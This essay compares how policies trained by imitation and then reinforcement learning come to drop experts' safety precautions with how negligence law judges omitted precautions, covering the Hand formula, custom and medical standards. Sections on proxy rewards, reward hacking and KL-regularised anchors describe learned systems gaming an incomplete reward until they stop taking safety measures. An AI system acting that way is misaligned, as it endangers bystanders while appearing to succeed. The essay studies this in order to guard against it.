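# How far may a learned policy depart from the caution of its demonstrators?

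## What does it mean for a learned policy to be less careful than the experts it copied?

Engineers often build the decision-making part of a robot, vehicle or medical device in two stages. They first train a program to copy the recorded behaviour of experts, then adjust it to score higher on some measure of success, such as deliveries per hour. The adjusted program can beat the experts on that measure, but it can also omit precautions they took, because those precautions used time or money without raising the score. Courts have judged similar omissions by people since at least the 1850s. When someone saves time or money by omitting a precaution and another person is harmed, a judge or jury decides whether the omission was acceptable. Machine learning researchers have instead set mathematical limits on how far a trained system may move from the behaviour it copied, and these limits do not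 always permit the same omissions as the courts do.

### Copying experts, then optimising

A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The demonstrator is the expert whose recorded behaviour the policy learns from. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the aim of imitation learning as a policy that closely replicates the expert's behaviour in the situations the demonstrations cover, and ideally also handles situations they leave out. The standard method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict which action the expert took in each recorded situation. The trained network can serve as a base policy, a model of the demonstrator's behaviour from which engineers measure later deviations. This model can be wrong about what the demonstrator would do, especially in situations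 with few recordings.

The second stage is usually reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to take the actions that earned more. Designers choose the reward, but they can rarely include everything they care about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, comfort, obedience to traffic law and much else. Much of this is hard to measure, and all of it has to be weighed against the rest. The agent therefore trains on a proxy reward, a score that omits some of what its designers want and can leave some harms uncounted.

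*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats true performance as the sum of an explicit reward U, which the agent sees, and an implicit reward I, which it does not. According to Carey, a good teacher may leave things out of U but must then show them in the demonstrations. Precautions are a large part of what such a teacher shows. A precaution is an act, such as slowing down, that has some downside but lowers the chance or size of a harm. When experts take precautions, their demonstrations include some of what they know about harms that the explicit reward leaves out.

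### A truck at a blind corner

For example, a warehouse truck may pass a blind corner many times a day. Expert drivers slow down there. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires drivers of such trucks to slow down and sound the horn wherever something obstructs their vision. Slowing adds 4 seconds, worth $0.04 if an hour of truck and driver is worth $36. Once in 1,000 passages, the experts go round at full speed. A collision with someone on the far side would cost $1,000,000.

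Suppose behaviour cloning has worked, so the base policy also slows 999 times in 1,000, and the proxy reward counts the value of time but not collisions. In 100,000 training passages, the base policy takes the corner fast about 100 times. Each fast passage scores 4 cents better than a slow one, so training makes fast passages more likely. As they become more frequent, training reinforces them further, and nothing in the reward counteracts this. Without intervention, the truck eventually never slows, and it scores about $40 more per 1,000 passages than the experts. The experts' rare lapses contributed to this by providing the first examples of taking the corner fast.

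Adding collisions to the reward may not stop a policy from dropping a precaution. Suppose, for illustration only, that one fast passage in a million ends in a collision. A policy that trains on 100,000 fast passages then has about a 90% chance of never meeting one. If it meets none, its training data contain $4,000 of saved time and no collision losses, although the expected loss over those passages was $100,000. A precaution tends to disappear because the time it takes lowers the reward on every passage. The harm it prevents, however, may be missing from the reward, or may be included but hardly ever occur in the training data. More data or a good simulator can help when the harm is rare, but not when the reward omits it.

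Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even if the reward only rarely departs from what the designers want, the resulting behaviour can be very bad, both in theory and in practice.

### Does this happen outside the example?

In simulation, a learned policy can become less careful than the experts it copied. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to copy a conventional insulin control program, tuned by specialists, for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. They then trained the copy further on a proxy reward that favoured spending less on insulin. Insulin in this setting is close to a pure precaution, since each dose costs money and its benefit is the damage the patient avoids. The true reward, a standard measure of health risk on which numbers nearer zero are better, fell from −72.6 thousand for the copy to −599 thousand after training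 on the proxy. A policy trained directly on health risk reached −43.4 thousand, so there was room to improve on the copy.

Two things limit what this result shows. The demonstrator was a program, not a person, and the experimenters adjusted the training settings partly to ensure the failure occurred so that they could test remedies for it. The result therefore shows how bad the loss can get, but not how often it would happen to a designer trying to avoid it.

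*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents 32 simulated household robot tasks, most of which offer a shortcut that finishes the job but risks breaking, burning or soaking something. If a simulator checks only whether the robot reached its goal, the shortcut and the careful route score the same. GR00T, a ready-made robot control model from NVIDIA, opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts and did so without damage in 4%. Training with a penalty for damage made other policies safer. On a plate-placing task, a policy that learned from scratch on task reward alone completed the task safely almost 0% of the time, compared with over 80% when the penalty was added. On a task of moving a cup of water, fine-tuning with the penalty raised safe success from 20% to 100% for a policy that had copied demonstrations of mixed quality.

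That last result shows that optimising a reward does not in itself make a policy less careful. The effect depends on what the reward includes. In the simulated racing of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a reward with a collision penalty of 2.4, against 0.5 in the default reward, produced markedly conservative driving and worse finishing places. In another condition, a heavy weight on overtaking produced more collisions than the default did. There is similar evidence from real driving data. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a policy from the driverless-car company Waymo that combined imitation with reinforcement learning on over 100,000 miles of recorded driving. The reward made the policy significantly more robust in difficult situations, and rewards for automated driving commonly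 include a term for avoiding collisions. However, *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) reports that driving policies can drift during reinforcement learning until they perform worse than the imitation policy they started from.

Designers should assign a penalty to every harm and let the optimiser weigh them where they can. But the damage penalty in OopsieVerse requires someone to specify by hand how fragile each object is, and it relies on a running tally of each object's condition that exists only in the simulator. When Balaji and colleagues moved to a real robot arm, they had to watch for breakages and spills instead. Most workplaces are like the real-robot setting. Designers will fail to anticipate some harms and be unable to measure others, and the experts' behaviour may be the only evidence in the training data that those harms exist.

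A learned policy is less careful than its demonstrators if it takes some precaution less often than they would in the same situation. This does not imply that the policy is worse. If the experts slowed out of habit at a corner where a locked gate keeps everyone out, a policy that stops slowing there has lost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues use a different criterion for reward hacking, applying the term only where the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, a truck that drops a useless precaution is not reward hacking, and a truck that drops a valuable one may not be either, if it makes up the lost reward elsewhere.

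### Measuring how far a policy has moved

One of the two main measures of deviation is the density ratio, which is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. Suppose a truck takes a corner fast once in 1,000 passages under the base policy and, after some training, once in 10 under the new one. The density ratio for going fast is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100. For slowing down it is 0.9 / 0.999, or about 0.90.

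The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) rolls these ratios into one number. It is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of the density ratio, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the truck:

0.1 × ln 100 + 0.9 × ln 0.90 ≈ 0.46 − 0.09 = 0.37 nats per passage.

A truck that never slowed would have a density ratio of 1,000 for going fast and a KL divergence of ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues explain the divergence by describing an observer who watches the actions and tries to tell which of the two policies produced them. If the new policy did, the divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer can expect to collect.

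Neither quantity includes a term for harm. A truck that took the corner fast and a truck that took an odd but harmless line through it would have the same divergence if the experts did both equally rarely. Such measures are meant to work without anyone having named the harm, which is also the main reason to expect their results to differ from those of a legal test that starts from the harm.

Researchers have proposed three main ways to use the base policy as an anchor. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by proxy reward, so it picks only actions the demonstrators might have taken. KL-regularised imitation lets the agent pursue the proxy reward but either penalises it for diverging from the base policy or caps the total divergence with a KL budget. Conservative offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, without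 trying actions out, and applies pessimism by scoring an action with a low estimate of its value when there is little data on it.

### Negligence, and the question of breach

Negligence is the branch of law that deals with harm done through want of care. A person who sues for it has to establish four things. The defendant owed a duty of care; the defendant breached that duty; the breach caused what happened; and the claimant suffered damage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the same structure to AI developers, who owe a duty to their customers and perhaps to third parties, and whom a court could hold liable for a breach that causes harm and loss. The element that bears on dropped precautions is breach, so the discussion here takes duty, causation and damage as given. The standard is reasonable care, the conduct that the law requires of a person who creates a risk to others. CALI's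 *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts casebook, advises students to look for a precaution that the defendant could have taken and did not, and then to ask whether leaving it out was reasonable, perhaps because it cost too much. One well-known way to answer, the Hand formula, compares that cost with the chance and size of the harm. The truck that stops slowing at the corner fits this inquiry almost exactly. (A safety rule such as OSHA's can complicate matters, because, as Lawfare notes, breaking certain rules counts as proof of unreasonableness without any weighing. The example leaves the rule aside so that the weighing can be seen.)

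Negligence law applies to people and companies, so a learned policy cannot itself be sued. As AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains, the law requires reasonable care of those who develop or deploy a technology. Applying that test to a trained network's actions is an analogy, and lawyers disagree about how far the analogy holds. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, wants researchers to adopt the reasonable person as an explicit target for model behaviour. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, objects that negligence rests on a "distinctly human notion of fault" and that AI has no clear comparison class, since a human standard would often be too low for a machine. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), which draws on the related law governing people who act for others, takes a middle position that suits the present question better than either. It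 treats AI agents as software and does not apply the law to them directly, but uses the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet.

A policy fails to take reasonable care, in the sense used here, if a person who drove the truck the same way, in the same warehouse and with the same reasons to expect someone behind the corner, would breach their duty of care. Whether a court would then blame the developer, the warehouse operator or no one is a separate question that depends on what each of them should have foreseen.

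## How does negligence law weigh a precaution against the harm it prevents?

Law teachers often use *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge, to explain how to judge a missing precaution. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided the case. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, lay in a row of six off a Manhattan pier. Two men working from a tug adjusted her ropes, and soon afterwards the whole row broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but she sank because nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

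Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because its bargee was away. He held that the bargee could not have prevented the collision, since the two men would have ignored any protest about the ropes. But a bargee on board would have found the hole and called for help, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. To explain why the absence was a fault, Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

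B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into this formula. He observed that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that, in a harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges in wartime haste, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The bargee in this case had told a false story, which Hand took as evidence that he had no excuse.

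The same three quantities appear in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, practitioners and scholars. Section 3, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, defines negligence as a failure to exercise "reasonable care under all the circumstances". It lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the "primary factors", so courts may consider others, and it does not combine the three in an inequality. The word "foreseeable" occurs twice in the section, as Zipursky (2009) notes. It qualifies both the likelihood and the severity, so a court considers the risk a reasonable person could have anticipated.

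### The blind corner in numbers

For the warehouse truck, B is the $0.04 cost of slowing and L is the $1,000,000 cost of a collision. If slowing removes the whole risk, the formula requires the truck to slow when the chance of a collision on a fast passage is greater than 0.04 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 25 million. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $0.10 and failing to slow is negligent. If it is 1 in 50 million, the expected loss is $0.02 and the truck may keep its speed.

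Someone watching the corner would find it very hard to tell these two cases apart. A warehouse with 20,000 passages a year, all of them fast, would have a collision every 500 years on average at the higher rate and every 2,500 years at the lower one. Whoever applies the test has to estimate P from other evidence, such as near misses or how often people walk there.

The result is just as sensitive to L. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, reports that US transport policy then valued a statistical life at $9.1 million, the amount worth spending to prevent one expected death. If a collision at the corner would kill someone, L is $9.1 million and the threshold falls to about 1 in 228 million. The truck must then slow at both rates, because even at 1 in 50 million the expected loss is $0.18.

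Precautions also come in degrees. A truck can slow a little, slow a lot, or stop and sound its horn. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* therefore interprets P as the difference that a precaution makes to the probability of injury, since few precautions reduce it to zero. This gives the marginal form of the Hand formula: take each further precaution until its added cost equals the expected harm it removes. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* states the same condition for product safety, where the efficient level equates incremental benefits with incremental costs. In symbols, let x be the money spent on care and p(x) the probability of harm that remains. If each extra dollar of care reduces the risk by less than the one before, the total cost x + p(x)L is lowest where

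−p′(x) × L = 1,

so that the last dollar spent on care removes exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Suppose the chance of a collision at full speed is 1 in 10 million, for an expected loss of $0.10, and slowing removes nine-tenths of it. Slowing costs $0.04 and removes $0.09 of expected loss, so the formula requires it. Stopping completely costs another $0.06 but can remove at most the remaining $0.01, so the formula does not require it. Comparing stopping only with full speed would hide this difference, because the total cost and the maximum benefit are both $0.10. In principle, the same step-by-step comparison could set any adjustable limit on a learned policy, including the fraction q that a quantilizer keeps.

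### One passage or a whole fleet?

Now suppose a company runs these trucks in many warehouses, and they pass such corners 100 million times a year. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 50 million per pass, never slowing leads to two collisions a year on average. It seems odd to call this reasonable when the company can predict the injuries, even if it can't predict who will be injured.

Adding the passages together does not change the result of the formula. Two collisions cost $2 million and slowing on every passage costs $4 million, so the burden is still twice the expected loss. But adding them together can justify precautions that would not be worthwhile for a single passage. Suppose there are 5,000 corners with 20,000 passages each a year, and a mirror that costs $100 a year halves the risk at a corner. The mirror removes only one cent of expected loss from each passage, but over a year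 it removes $200, so the company should install it.

The average can also hide differences between corners. If both collisions happen at the busiest fifth of the corners, and those corners have a fifth of the passages, the chance of a collision there is 1 in 10 million per passage. Slowing only at those corners would cost $800,000 a year and prevent $2 million in losses, so the trucks should slow there. A company that looked only at its fleet-wide rate would wrongly conclude that its trucks need not slow anywhere.

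*Carroll Towing* does not settle whether to judge the single act or the practice. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that the bargee's absence could have contributed to the loss only during the short time when the barge broke loose and drifted, and that a late lunch might have excused his absence then. But he also points out that if this owner needed a man on board, so did every other barge owner in the harbour, which makes the burden much larger than keeping one man aboard for an afternoon.

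Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, thinks the formula works best for repeated risks that people have time to plan for, such as a shipping company's decision about whether its vessels should carry radios. When an individual is careless on a single occasion, the right precaution is usually obvious, and the question is whether others could fairly expect that person to take it. A learned policy is much closer to the shipping company's decision, because its developers can examine it before any truck moves and every truck then repeats it. It therefore makes sense to apply the formula to the policy's conduct over all its passages, with the risk estimated separately for different kinds of corner.

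### Does the agent's reward count as a burden?

The truck's proxy reward rises by four cents whenever it goes fast, but only the real cost behind that reward can count as a burden in the legal sense. Here that cost is the time of a truck and a driver. If the designers doubled the reward for each second saved, training would push the truck harder towards speed, but slowing down would not cost anyone more. It is less clear whether saving that time can justify a risk to a stranger when only the company benefits.

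On an economic reading, a person's private gain can justify a risk to others, because a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. Wright disagrees, relying partly on the first two Restatements, of 1934 and 1965, which weighed risk against "what the law regards as the utility of the act". Their comments accept the unavoidable risks of manufacturing mainly because the whole community benefits, and less because the owners profit. A comment in the 1934 version allows someone to drive through a city street at 15 miles an hour on the most trivial errand, but at 40 or 50 only for a purpose such as putting out a fire or saving a life.

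According to Wright, courts permit an activity to put outsiders at significant risk only if everyone in society shares the benefit, the risk is necessary for that benefit and as low as feasible, and the benefit greatly outweighs the risk. Purely private gains, he says, do not count. He cites the legal historian Gary Schwartz, who examined all the nineteenth-century appellate decisions on tort liability in California and New Hampshire and found that neither state's court had ever excused a missing precaution merely because it cost money. This is good evidence about those two states in the nineteenth century, but much weaker evidence about courts today.

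Private and shared gains can also overlap, since faster warehouses may lower prices for everyone. But a company that cited lower prices would still have to show that the risk was necessary. It could hardly show this at a blind corner, because expert drivers slow down there and the warehouse keeps running.

Urgency can justify greater risk. In *McGhee v. United States* (1946), one of the cases Wright discusses, Hand excused a ship's operator for leaving Glasgow without inspecting the hull, because sailing promptly in wartime served "the most vital national interests". CLIC's *Standard of care*, a guide to Hong Kong law, similarly explains that courts may allow greater risks to save life, but that a worthwhile activity does not excuse avoidable dangers. A truck carrying blood to an operating theatre might therefore pass the corner at a speed that would be negligent for a truck carrying printer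 paper. A proxy reward based only on travel time does not account for this difference in urgency.

### Is the formula about efficiency?

The economic reading owes most to Richard Posner, a law professor and later a federal judge. In 1972 he argued from a sample of American appellate decisions between 1875 and 1905 that negligence law had broadly aimed at an efficient level of accidents, and that Hand had only made the standard explicit. The reasoning is that if a company must pay for a harm whenever the missing precaution would have cost less, it saves money by taking every precaution that is worth its cost and no others, which keeps the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell later made the broader claim, quoted by Keating, that law "should depend solely on concerns for human welfare".

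By this reasoning, the fleet's trucks should not slow at a risk of 1 in 50 million, because society would spend $4 million to avoid $2 million of harm. However, the company keeps the $4 million, while two people a year suffer the $2 million of harm. They cannot recover their losses in negligence because the company was not negligent. Critics of the economic reading consider this unfair even if the total cost is lower.

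Wright also denies that courts decide cases in this way. He found that Hand mentioned weighing risk against burden in only eleven negligence opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and argues that Hand decided none of them on that basis. In the last, *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand called attempts to quantify the factors "illusory", useful at most for directing attention to whichever factor mattered. Between 1947 and July 2002, the federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times, and 25 of those citations came from the court on which Posner sat. Juries rarely hear of the formula. Under the Wisconsin instruction that CALI reprints, for example, jurors consider the care that a reasonable person would use.

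Wright thinks even *Carroll Towing* does not follow the formula. Any genuine excuse for the bargee's absence would apparently have cleared the owner, however large the risk, so the formula explains the result only if the burden was zero. Posner and his co-author William Landes instead inferred that the burden of staying was very low, because the bargee gave no good reason for being away.

Many of the cases fit both readings because the precaution was such a small burden. In 1902 a Nebraska court held that a railway should have locked a turntable on which a four-year-old was hurt. Landes and Posner quote the court's statement that the danger outweighed the slight interference a lock would cause. Wright reads the decision as requiring only precautions that are very little trouble to the landowner. *Barbarino v. Stanhope Steamship Co.* (1945) is closer to the truck. A cargo-loading firm had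 not warned its men to stand clear while it raised a boom. Booms very rarely fell, but a warning would have taken only a few seconds and a falling boom would have killed or seriously injured someone. Hand could not excuse the omission, although he ordered a new trial instead of holding the firm liable at once. Neither case shows what a court would do if the burden of a precaution were small but still greater than the expected harm.

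Wright's counts are strong evidence that judges seldom do the arithmetic, but weaker evidence about what judges and juries consider, since a judge can weigh the burden of a precaution against the danger without citing Hand, and juries usually give no reasons. Wright himself cites Schwartz's notes to a draft of the third Restatement, according to which courts in a majority of states recognised the balancing approach as authoritative. Levmore (2019), in *Richard Posner and the Negligence Principle*, thinks that the formula comes close to stating tort law's dominant principle, and that the principle is older than Hand.

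Keating accepts the formula but rejects the economic reading of it. He was replying to a 2015 article by Benjamin Zipursky, who wanted to remove the formula from negligence law and keep ordinary care as the law's central idea. Keating objects that courts would lose a valuable tool, since the formula lets them find a whole trade's customary care inadequate. But he agrees with Zipursky that negligence concerns what people owe one another, and that a court should not treat the two sides as a single person balancing her own gains and losses.

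Keating also relies on Hand, who wrote in 1940 that judging due care always involves a "choice between incommensurables". Keating gives the example of a toy figure with a spinning blade. Some children would enjoy the more realistic toy, but the blade would seriously injure others, and no market price determines how much enjoyment an injury is worth. Keating holds that negligence law treats physical safety as especially urgent, so a dollar of convenience does not simply offset a dollar of injury.

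An economist can answer that any decision to permit some risk implies a rate of exchange, and that stating the rate is better than hiding it. This is a fair argument for using numbers, but it does not show that the rate should be one to one. Someone who thinks bodily injury deserves twice the weight can multiply L by two, which moves the threshold at the corner from 1 in 25 million to 1 in 50 million. Keating's view is compatible with using the formula this way as a rough guide, but Wright's is not, because he would leave out the company's savings altogether.

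### Small risks in English law

The House of Lords considered a very small risk in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). A batsman at a Manchester cricket ground hit a ball over a fence that rose about 17 feet above the pitch, and it struck Miss Stone nearly 100 yards away outside her house. Balls had reached the road only about six times in several decades. The Lords restored the trial judge's decision that the club had not been negligent. Lord Porter reasoned that a remote possibility of injury is not enough to establish negligence, and that the injury must be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it.

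Landes and Posner explain the result by cost, since the chance of harm was remote and the club would have needed a larger ground or an extremely high fence to prevent it. But Wright points out that the Lords treated the size of the risk as decisive. Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, under which a sufficiently valuable game could justify a substantial risk.

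In *The refreshing SCC*, part of an exchange between tort lawyers, Wright (2008) combines *Bolton* with a later decision, *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, into a two-level rule. Exposing someone to a substantial risk is negligent whatever it would cost to avoid, unless the people at risk benefit from it. Exposing someone to a small but real risk may be negligent unless there is a valid reason not to avoid it, such as considerable expense. In the same exchange, Robert Stevens calls Hand's test "nonsense" but thinks it uncontroversial that the severity of an injury and the cost of preventing it affect how likely the injury must be before someone has to guard against it.

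Under the two-level rule, unlike the Hand formula, the reasoning depends on whether a court looks at one passage or at the fleet. For one passage, the risk is tiny, at 1 in 50 million, but slowing costs only four cents, which is hardly a considerable expense, so a driver should probably slow. For the fleet, slowing costs $4 million a year, which is a considerable expense, but two collisions a year may well be a substantial risk, and expense is no defence when the risk is substantial. The truck would probably have to slow in either case, whereas the Hand formula allowed it to keep its speed in both.

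More recent practice looks closer to ordinary balancing. In *Lewis v Wandsworth*, a cricket ball hit a woman on a path beside a pitch in a London park. The trial judge had awarded her £16,911.84, according to the judgment published by The National Archives, but the High Court decided on appeal that the council had no duty to warn people on the path. Goudie (2020), in *Liability for Accident in Public Park*, describes the approach as considering how serious an accident might be, how likely it is, and what measures could prevent it or make it less serious.

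### Companies that priced the risk first

Jurors may punish a company for carefully weighing cost against risk before it acts, even if that is what reasonable care means. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this with almost 500 people eligible for jury service, who each considered a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the harm it would prevent. Participants awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, more often when the company had analysed the risk, even if the analysis was sound. The awards were larger when the company followed government practice and put a higher value on a life, apparently because participants used that value as a starting point for their own figure.

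Real verdicts suggest why. In 1994 a six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and then $0.50 per vehicle, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi suggests that jurors in such cases compare the fifty cents with a child's death, when they should compare it with the small reduction in risk from each latch. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun was not surprised by the experiment, given the outrage when people learned that Ford had rejected an $11 safety change to its Pinto on cost-benefit grounds.

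Viscusi later found again, in *Punitive Damages*, that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, although the size of the awards depended on how the trial presented the analysis. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi compared almost 500 jury-eligible people with a sample of state judges. The jurors made especially large errors in applying negligence rules when the probability was low and the loss was great, as at the blind corner. The judges had more accurate beliefs about risk and were less inclined to demand zero risk.

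These experiments used invented cases, and punitive damages are a separate matter from negligence. Whether the jurors made a mistake is also disputable. Viscusi judges the jurors by the cost-benefit standard, but Wright would say they applied the correct standard, because they condemned a company for knowingly endangering others for its own profit.

A collision penalty in a learned policy's reward function is a written record of the value its designers put on an injury, and a claimant's lawyer could show it to a jury beside the four cents the truck saved. That might tempt designers to leave the penalty out, which would make the policy more dangerous. Viscusi saw the same temptation in the car industry. A recall over faulty ignition switches had exposed General Motors' inattention to systematic safety analysis, and in 2015 he attributed that inattention to the courts' hostility towards such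 analyses. He proposed that companies should value lives more highly in these analyses and that the law should protect companies that carry them out.

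## Does following or leaving expert practice settle whether conduct was careful?

A company accused of negligence can defend itself by pointing to custom instead of showing the jury its own calculations. Custom is what people in a trade or profession ordinarily do, used as evidence of reasonable care. It is negligence law's closest equivalent to a measure of distance from demonstrations, because it compares the defendant with people who know the work. In most fields a jury may consider custom but need not follow it, though medicine was long an exception.

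### Two tugs without radios

The leading American authority is Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), written fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning of stronger winds the evening before the gale, but neither tug received it because the only radio sets on board, which belonged to the masters, were out of order.

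Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed the trade's usual practice. Hand answered that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts make the final decision, and for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of distant weather.

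Hand's holding is narrower than his language. He found that the trade had no custom about radios, since some tugs carried them and some did not, so he could side with the more careful owners without condemning a practice that everyone followed. In *Carroll Towing*, as extracted in CALI's casebook, he even remarked that if barges customarily had nobody aboard at night, custom should perhaps control.

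Hand also relied on expert conduct to decide what a careful master would have done with a forecast. The masters of four other tows had received the milder morning report, or something like it, and had put in at the Breakwater. He thought courts seldom had such good evidence of what impartial experts would do in the circumstances of the case. But three of the four masters had acted partly because they saw the first one turn in, so their decisions were fewer than four independent judgments. A set of demonstrations can have the same weakness if the drivers learned from one another.

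### Doing less than custom, and doing more

Under the modern rule in section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, complying with custom is evidence that a person was not negligent, and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but a jury may find otherwise in either case. H2O's course notes, *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, quote the official comment that compliance confirms only that someone "behaved in an ordinary way". Pope's *Standard of care slides* note that defendants rely on compliance and claimants on departure.

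Evidence that a defendant departed from customary practice can support a finding of negligence. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant had cut himself on a shower door made of ordinary glass. Local builders had been using safety glass in replacements for most of two decades. New York's highest court held that this practice, with other evidence, could support a verdict against the landlord. It still ordered a new trial because the jury had also heard about a statute that did not protect this tenant. In the opinion, reprinted in H2O's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, the court left the jury to judge whether the custom was reasonable. It repeated Judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that usual practice may be evidence of what people ought to do but does not determine it.

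If drivers throughout the trade slow at blind corners, someone hit by a truck that did not slow can prove the custom and ask the jury to infer negligence. The company can reply that a locked gate made slowing pointless there, or that the truck's sensor could detect what was around the corner. Such replies are less likely to help a company that broke a safety statute. As Kritchevsky (2018) notes in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?*, most American courts treat the violation as negligence in itself.

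Courts once treated departures from custom more strictly. In *Simpson v. Hand* (1841), which Kritchevsky identifies as the first case to use the term "negligence per se", a ship had anchored at night in a busy waterway without the customary lights. No statute required the lights, but the Pennsylvania court held that leaving them off was negligence in itself, because approaching vessels would expect them. Kritchevsky finds no clear explanation of why judges later reserved this treatment for statutory violations, and she would treat a violation of either custom or statute only as evidence of negligence.

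The missing lights also show that a custom can change the risk. If people on foot in a warehouse know that trucks always slow at a corner, they may step out without looking. A truck that no longer slows there is then more dangerous than it would be in a second warehouse where trucks never slowed, so accident figures from the second warehouse would understate P in the first.

Taking more care than is customary rarely counts against anyone, unless the extra caution creates a danger of its own, such as a sudden stop in front of another truck. But a company that does more can raise the standard for others, as the one towing line with radios did, and for itself. CALI notes that claimants look for a defendant's internal protocols and use them to show that it fell short of what it thought proper, which may discourage companies from writing protocols down.

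The technical measures of deviation do not distinguish more caution from less. If expert drivers stop completely at a corner as rarely as they take it fast, a policy that always stops has the same KL divergence as one that always goes fast. Under section 13, a claimant hurt at the corner could use the policy's speed against the company, but would seldom gain anything from showing that it always stopped.

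Demonstrators' practice can also differ from the custom of their trade. Recordings of six drivers in one warehouse show only how those six drive, and a court would want to know whether the rest of the trade drives that way too. A policy can therefore copy its demonstrators perfectly and still depart from custom.

### Why doctors long set their own standard

In an ordinary negligence case, the jury can decide that a custom was careless. But in American medical cases, jurors traditionally decided only whether the doctor had followed professional custom, as expert witnesses described it. The main reason is that laypeople can judge the safety of a shower door but not the dose of an anaesthetic.

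It therefore matters whose custom counts. In *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968), an anaesthetist in New Bedford, Massachusetts, gave a woman eight milligrams of a spinal anaesthetic during childbirth, and she was left with a numb, weak leg. That dose was customary in New Bedford, but some medical witnesses said that good practice was five milligrams or less. The trial judge had told the jury that if New Bedford doctors were "fifty percent inferior" to Boston's, the defendant had to meet only the New Bedford standard. The state's highest court called this absurd and instead required the skill of the average qualified practitioner, taking account of advances in the profession. Developers who collect demonstrations at a single hospital or warehouse may likewise be copying a local habit.

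English law gave doctors similar protection in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke both hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without a muscle relaxant or physical restraint. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would act differently. The jury found for the hospital.

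In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords limited how far courts must defer to expert opinion. A two-year-old had suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital. The doctor on call had not come, and experts disagreed about whether, if she had, it would have been negligent not to put a tube in his airway. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court need not accept expert opinion unless it has a logical basis, which means that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected courts to reject such opinion only rarely, and the Lords accepted the defence's expert opinion in this case. *Bolitho* thus returns to the comparison behind the Hand formula, but the profession makes it first and the court reviews it.

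Many American states protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court required support from a "considerable number of recognized and respected professionals", without saying how many. In *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), Texas had rejected tests based on how many doctors support a treatment, and asked instead what a reasonable and prudent doctor would do.

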